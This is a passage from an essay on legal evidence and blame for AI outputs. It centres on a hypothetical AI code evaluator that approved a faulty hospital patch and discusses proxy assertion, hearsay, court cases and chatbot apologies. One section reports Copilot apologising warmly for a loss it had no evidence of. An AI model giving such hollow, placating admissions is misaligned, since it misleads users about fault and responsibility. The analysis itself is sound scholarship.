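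A Pace University law blog objects that most hearsay exceptions assume a human speaker. For example, courts may admit what someone said in the shock of a startling event, on the theory that there was no time to make anything up, but an AI system can't be startled. The business records exception seems more promising because it depends on a routine, so it might cover the log of an evaluator that checks every patch overnight. Roth had already argued against broadly excluding machine statements, partly because the hearsay rule keeps out a lot of relevant evidence and many of its exceptions rest on tradition. Bellin's proposal seems better suited to a chatbot's stray remark about who committed a crime. Draft Rule 707 is more useful for an evaluator with a measured error rate, because it makes that rate part of the judge's decision.

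### Matching safeguards to errors

The hospital's lawyers can work out how the verdict on the patch might be wrong without knowing whether the evaluator is a speaker. They can then look for evidence of each possible error.

| What may have gone wrong | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The evaluator misses this kind of bug | Independent tests on similar patches with known defects |
| Someone gave it the wrong file | The log, and questions to the person who ran it |
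| "Safe" meant only that the patch passed its tests | The developers' written definition of the verdict |
| The developers had replaced the model since its last test | Version records and a new test |
| The reviewer resubmitted the patch until it passed | A record of every submission, and questions to the reviewer |

Cross-examination helps with two of these errors, and in both cases the lawyers would question a person. Whether a judge classified the verdict as hearsay or as a reading, the judge would need test results to find out whether the evaluator misses this kind of bug, and would need to let the lawyers ask the reviewer how she got the verdict.

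## Whose statement an AI output is, and who is to blame when it is wrong

Annette Baier held that someone we trust can betray us, while something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. But when a device disappoints us, a person is often to blame. If a driver's brakes fail, for example, he may well have a grievance against the mechanic who claimed to have replaced them.

Suppose a software vendor built the evaluator and sold it to the reviewer's company, where managers told her to take a quick look at whatever it approved and then merge it. The patch to the hospital's software then mixes up patients' records. The hospital could blame the vendor, the company or the reviewer, depending partly on whose statement "correct and safe to merge" was.

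### Speaking through a machine

A proxy assertion is one made through another person or a device, and it is one of many ways people act through each other. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, gives the examples of a landlord who sells his property through an estate agent and a jury that announces its verdict through a foreperson. The verdict is the jury's even though the foreperson speaks the words. On the proxy view of AI, a company or a user speaks through the system in much the same way, so the verdict on the patch could be an assertion by the vendor or by the reviewer's company, although nobody at either had studied the patch.

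Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, divides authorship between the machine and whoever deploys it. The machine supplies the content of the message. Whoever deploys the machine supplies the force, which makes the words an assertion or a promise, and takes responsibility for them. A thermometer doesn't supply content, because its designer can predict what it will show at any temperature. But probably nobody had thought through the driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk until Google Maps produced them, so the content came from the system. Nickel still thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for what it asserts. He compares the system to an eight-year-old, Lisa, whose father, Bart, sends her to buy whole wheat flour. Lisa chooses the brand and deals with the shop, but anyone who wants to know why the family bought whole wheat flour has to ask Bart.

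A proxy can also commit someone to a claim they have never considered. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, explain this with conditional statements. Before the 2020 US election, a speaker asserts that if Biden wins, he will tackle the pandemic. Once he wins, she is committed to the claim that he will tackle it, without saying anything more. In the same way, a state that taxes income at 6% is committed to demanding $3,000 from a woman who earns $50,000, even if no official has heard of her. A tax collector who writes to her puts that commitment into words. Green and Michel argue that he doesn't need the complex intentions Grice described, as long as he has authority to speak for the state and stays within its commitments.

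Green and Michel then replace the official with two imaginary machines. Traffic I photographs speeding cars and sends the drivers letters demanding 50 euros. It conveys that a driver owes the money, but they doubt that it asserts this, because it has no mental representations of how things are or should be. RobotCop stops drivers, asks about their circumstances, and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel think such a machine could have beliefs and objectives without being conscious, and could therefore make assertions on behalf of the police. They claim only that engineers could build it.

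The difference between the two machines matters less for blame than for the theory of assertion. A woman whose car was in the garage that day will complain to the municipality if Traffic I demands 50 euros from her, and to the police if RobotCop wrongly accuses her of speeding. She doesn't need to know in either case whether the machine asserted anything. RobotCop's discretion does cause a problem, though, because the police can't easily foresee what it will accuse people of.

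### The skin-cancer app

Anyone who holds the proxy view still has to identify the person or organisation that is speaking. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, examine one candidate, the programmer, in a dialogue between a philosopher and an engineer named Alfred. The philosopher's doctor ran a photograph of a mole through SkinVision, a machine learning app. The app printed "Malignancy chance = 73%", and the doctor removed the mole. Alfred insists that the app said nothing and that only the doctor said anything.

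The philosopher says it would then be a strange coincidence that the doctor's opinion matched the printout so well. Alfred explains that the designers labelled the outputs to help doctors know what to say. But a label can be informative only if it has information to convey, so Alfred suggests instead that the programmer is speaking through the app, as she does when she writes a program that prints "Hello World".

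The philosopher then imagines a programmer who leaves the app's neural network alone but changes the label, so that the photograph of the mole now produces "Subject is guilty of second degree murder". If the output means whatever she wants it to mean, SkinVision is now a very bad piece of legal software. Alfred objects that the app's training made it a medical detector, and that a new label can't change this. The English words might seem to carry the meaning by themselves, so the philosopher adds a case without words. A red light blinks when a car's camera picks up a stop sign. If the programmer secretly decides that the light stands for giraffes, it seems wrong to conclude that she now has a bad giraffe detector.

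Alfred falls back on arguing that it doesn't matter what the app means as long as it causes doctors to operate on the right patients. The philosopher answers that one could also treat people as obstacles to steer around, without attributing any beliefs to them, but would lose something by doing so. Cappelen and Dever want to show that the meaning of AI outputs deserves a theory, and don't claim to have refuted Alfred.

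The perverse programmer shows that a private decision doesn't fix what an output means. This is compatible with the proxy view, because a company can't secretly decide what its spokesman's words mean either. But the example is a good reason to consider the label separately from the network when assigning blame. If a programmer at the vendor had swapped two labels, so that patches the model classified as broken came out as "correct and safe to merge", the model would have worked correctly and the mistake would be hers. If the labels were right and the model missed the bug, she did nothing wrong, and the hospital should look at how others trained and tested the model. She doesn't seem to be the one asserting that the patch is correct in either case. She may have left the firm years ago, and she no more vouches for the verdict than a typesetter vouches for a newspaper article. The company that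 offers the verdict to customers is a better candidate for the one asserting it.

### Authorising words in advance

Even the company has a good excuse, because nobody there knew about the patch, chose the sentence or believed it. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr makes this the main objection to the proxy view. He accepts that view for simple transactions. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon should apologize. But he imagines a more capable assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning in its owner's home. It says the sun is shining when it isn't, or fails to turn on the oven at 6 pm, and the owner comes home to a cold dinner. Amazon can reply that the manual warned of mistakes, that the device is working as advertised, and that no technician can make it learn what it hasn't yet learned.

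Löhr concludes that Amazon is responsible for its chatbot but not for many of the particular statements it makes. He calls the result a speech act responsibility gap. It differs from the gap philosophers discuss when a self-driving car kills someone, because an assertion creates an obligation to a particular person. The owner of Alexa 2.0 expects someone to answer to him for the false statement, but nobody can.

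A defender of the proxy view can reply that organisations often authorise statements before anyone knows what they will be. A shop owner who tells an assistant to answer questions about the stock doesn't approve each answer. We can use the conditional commitments that Green and Michel describe to work out what a company has authorised. If the vendor's contract promises that every patch the evaluator approves meets its specification, then the approval commits the vendor to the claim that this patch does, although nobody at the vendor has seen the patch. If the contract promises only an accuracy rate, the vendor has vouched for the evaluator but not for this patch.

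The reviewer's company may have committed itself to more than the vendor did. If the company relied on the evaluator's verdict and wrote to the hospital that it had verified the patch, it made that assertion itself. It can't defend the letter by pointing out that the vendor promised only an accuracy rate.

Löhr's objection is therefore strong against a general assistant, whose maker may never have committed to getting the weather right. It is much weaker against an evaluator that a vendor sells for a single purpose. His examples also depend on a product that keeps learning after the sale, but a vendor can keep its evaluator fixed between releases and test each release.

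Companies may still try to keep their commitments vague. Nickel imagined a firm whose dialogue system sells airline tickets but fails to account for a price rise. The firm claims that the sales aren't binding because they didn't reflect its intentions. That argument is weak if the firm accepts the sales its system makes at the right price. Nickel expected legal and institutional rules to settle part of the question of whose statement a computer's output is.

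Löhr thinks the gap leaves two unattractive options. People can broaden the concept of responsibility to include some chatbots, which he prefers, or they can deny that chatbots speak and be left with no language for what they do. The second option isn't as bad as he suggests, because people already say that a fuel gauge reads empty or that a blood test came back positive without supposing that anyone has asserted it. They can say "the evaluator returned a pass" in the same way.

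### Blame under each answer

If the evaluator is the speaker, the reviewer's resentment at least has the right target. But the evaluator can't compensate the hospital, and on Butlin and Viebahn's account nobody can sanction it unless something can be bad for it. Its guilt also wouldn't excuse anyone else. When an employee lies to a customer, the customer can blame the employee and still ask why the employer gave him that job. Someone convinced that the evaluator testifies should likewise question whoever gave it the job of approving patches for a hospital.

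If the reviewer's company is the speaker, it has told the hospital something false. The hospital can demand the grounds for the claim, and the company has to defend the claim or withdraw it. The company may deserve blame for claiming more than it had grounds to, even if each of its engineers worked carefully. If it relied on an accuracy figure that the vendor had made up, it can pass much of the blame to the vendor.

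If the verdict was an instrument reading, nobody asserted that the patch was correct, and blame depends on who failed to take care. The vendor, as the maker, should have tested the evaluator, published its error rates and the range of code it can judge reliably, and told customers when it replaced the model. Somebody should have calibrated the evaluator on the kind of code the company writes. The user should have submitted the right file and used the evaluator only within its published range.

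Suppose the vendor had tested the evaluator only on Python and said so prominently in the manual. The hospital patch contained database code, but the company's test engineer never tried the evaluator on database code, and nobody passed the warning on to the reviewer. Most of the blame then belongs to the engineer, or to the managers if they gave him no time for the tests. If the vendor had instead advertised the evaluator for database code without testing it on any, most of the blame would belong to the vendor.

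These last two answers often identify the same people, but they differ when everyone has been careful. Suppose the vendor's tests were thorough, the patch was in range, and it was one of the few bad ones such an evaluator was bound to let through. On the instrument view, there may be nobody to blame, although the company might still owe the hospital compensation for a risk the company chose to run. If the company had asserted that the patch was correct, it would also owe the hospital a retraction, because it told the hospital something false.

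### Apologies from chatbots

If the reviewer pastes the crash report into the chat window, the evaluator may well produce an apology that can be mistaken for an admission of fault. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, describe a user who began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier wrong answer had cost $130. Copilot's reply expressed sorrow and sympathy, stressed the importance of the user's trust, and offered to help put things right. The only evidence of the earlier answer in the conversation was the complaint itself, so Copilot would presumably have apologised for an invented loss too.

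The paper contrasts two extremes. A rote apology is like the recording a bank plays to callers on hold, which the bank could replace with music and make little difference. A categorical apology, a term from Nick Smith, is the weightiest kind. Its twelve typical features include accepting responsibility for the wrong, actually being responsible for it, feeling appropriate emotions such as guilt, and committing to make amends and not reoffend. Magnus and colleagues argue that Copilot's longer and warmer reply is no better an apology than the bank's recording. They admit that this comparison doesn't prove that chatbots can't apologise at all, since many real apologies fall short of Smith's ideal.

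They therefore add that apologising is an act, like an umpire's call, and so requires the right standing as well as the right words. It also requires beliefs about oneself, whereas a chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of first-person language. What models believe is unsettled, so the point about standing is more secure. Even an evaluator with beliefs about itself might be unable to repay anyone or change how it works.

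Magnus and colleagues grant that Mallory's proposal that users engage in make-believe may explain how people learn from a chatbot's statements. But pretending that the chatbot is sorry when it apologizes tells the user only about the pretended character. For the same reason, the reviewer can't learn from the evaluator's apology whether the vendor skipped a test or her own company did.

A company could apologise through its chatbot. On the proxy view, Copilot's reply would be Microsoft's apology if Microsoft had authorised Copilot to accept responsibility and refund the $130. Without that authority, nobody has apologised to the user, even though the reply reads as an apology. Companies have a reason to let chatbots produce such apologies anyway. Magnus and colleagues cite research in which users preferred chatbot apologies that included explanatory detail and empathy. They also cite a paper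 that describes apologies as a way to sustain consumers' trust after a failure.

### Judgments and statutes

Courts have had to decide who is responsible for chatbot outputs without settling whether chatbots make statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot, which the tribunal took to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything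 on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The airline offered roughly the excuse that Nickel had imagined eleven years earlier. The tribunal treated the answer as the company's own representation, which fits the proxy view, but it also asked whether the company had been careful, as one would if the answer were an instrument reading.

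In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the output falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a full trial. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI warned users about errors and Riehl quickly established that the claim was false. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages.

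The two decisions are compatible because Moffatt relied on the answer and lost money, while Riehl didn't believe what he read and never published it. Neither binds courts elsewhere, but *Walters* suggests that a warning can weaken the case for treating an output as a company's assertion. A vendor that sold its evaluator as a replacement for human checking should get less protection from a warning about possible mistakes, because it encouraged customers to rely on the verdicts.

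Other claimants have treated the chatbot as a product. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, explain that courts traditionally regarded software as information or a service, so a claimant had to prove negligence tied to a specific human error. They find that courts have begun to treat this approach as incomplete and to consider an AI system's design and foreseeable use. In one of their examples, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a teenager died after long conversations with a chatbot. The federal judge allowed claims about the product's design to proceed and was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The hospital's lawyers could likewise argue that the vendor designed the evaluator badly, without having to show that anyone asserted anything.

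Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. In the patch case, the vendor and the reviewer's company couldn't blame the evaluator, but they could still blame each other or the reviewer.

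### Intent without a mind

Some legal rules depend on what a party intended, and they seem hard to apply when a machine acted and no person had the particular act in mind. Gervais and Nay argue that this difficulty comes from a mistaken idea of what intent does in law. On their functional account, legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and does not describe anyone's inner state.

Their main example from contract law is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954). Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court held him to it because it judged his intent by what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed to the buyer. American statutes on electronic transactions go further and recognise contracts that "electronic agents" form without human review. The decision to deploy the system counts as the necessary intent. In criminal law, courts infer intent from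 the circumstances, and they convict corporations even though corporations have no minds.

Gervais and Nay conclude that courts should ask whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without having to decide whether the system really has intentions. Courts should attribute that conduct to a human principal through existing rules, such as those that make employers responsible for their employees' conduct. Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI because they think these rules make it unnecessary in practice.

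This account works well for contracts, since the other party needs to know whether it has a deal. It also shows that the argument from intention against AI testimony needn't decide a lawsuit. But it doesn't by itself identify who was at fault. Both the vendor and the reviewer's company used the evaluator, and attributing its verdict to one of them doesn't show that either did anything wrong. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite, describe another legal strategy for entities that lack intentions, which is to require them to behave reasonably. That seems to fit the patch better, because nobody suggests that the vendor or the company meant to mix up patients' records.

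### The reviewer who could not have checked

The reviewer was the last person to handle the patch, so her name is on the merge and she is the easiest to blame. Löhr's discussion of responsibility gaps explains that people usually accept an excuse from someone who had no control over an event, couldn't have foreseen it and wasn't negligent. Suppose her managers expect her to review 40 patches in an eight-hour day, which leaves 12 minutes for each, and a proper check of the hospital patch would have taken two hours. She could have clicked "reject", but she had no way to find out in 12 minutes that she should. Blaming her for not checking is unfair, and the managers who set the quota are better candidates for blame.

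The company could also treat her unfairly by judging each failure on its own. With the error rates used earlier, about 5 of every 815 approved patches are defective. A reviewer who follows instructions and merges all of them will merge the defective ones too, however conscientious she is. If the company disciplines her whenever one of those fails, it punishes her for an error rate that it accepted when it told her to rely on the evaluator.

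In 2018 Elaine Herzberg became the first person to die in a collision with a self-driving car, which Uber was testing with a human driver on board. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and they criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers. Löhr reports that the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She could have watched the road, as Uber employed her to do. By contrast, the reviewer who spent her full 12 minutes on the patch did what her employer had asked, and looking harder in that time might not have revealed the bug.

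She does deserve blame for what was in her control. If she resubmitted the patch until it passed, or ignored a notice that the evaluator was unreliable on database code, she helped to cause the failure. She would also be at fault if she told the hospital that she had checked the code herself, because she would be making an assertion of her own without grounds. The case is harder if she can't merge anything without ticking a form's only box, marked "reviewed and verified". By ticking it she asserts something she knows is untrue, but if she would have lost her job for refusing, much of the blame belongs to whoever designed the form. The company could instead let her record that the evaluator approved the patch and that she spent 12 minutes reading it. The hospital would then know what it was relying on, and the company couldn't later claim that she had vouched for the code.
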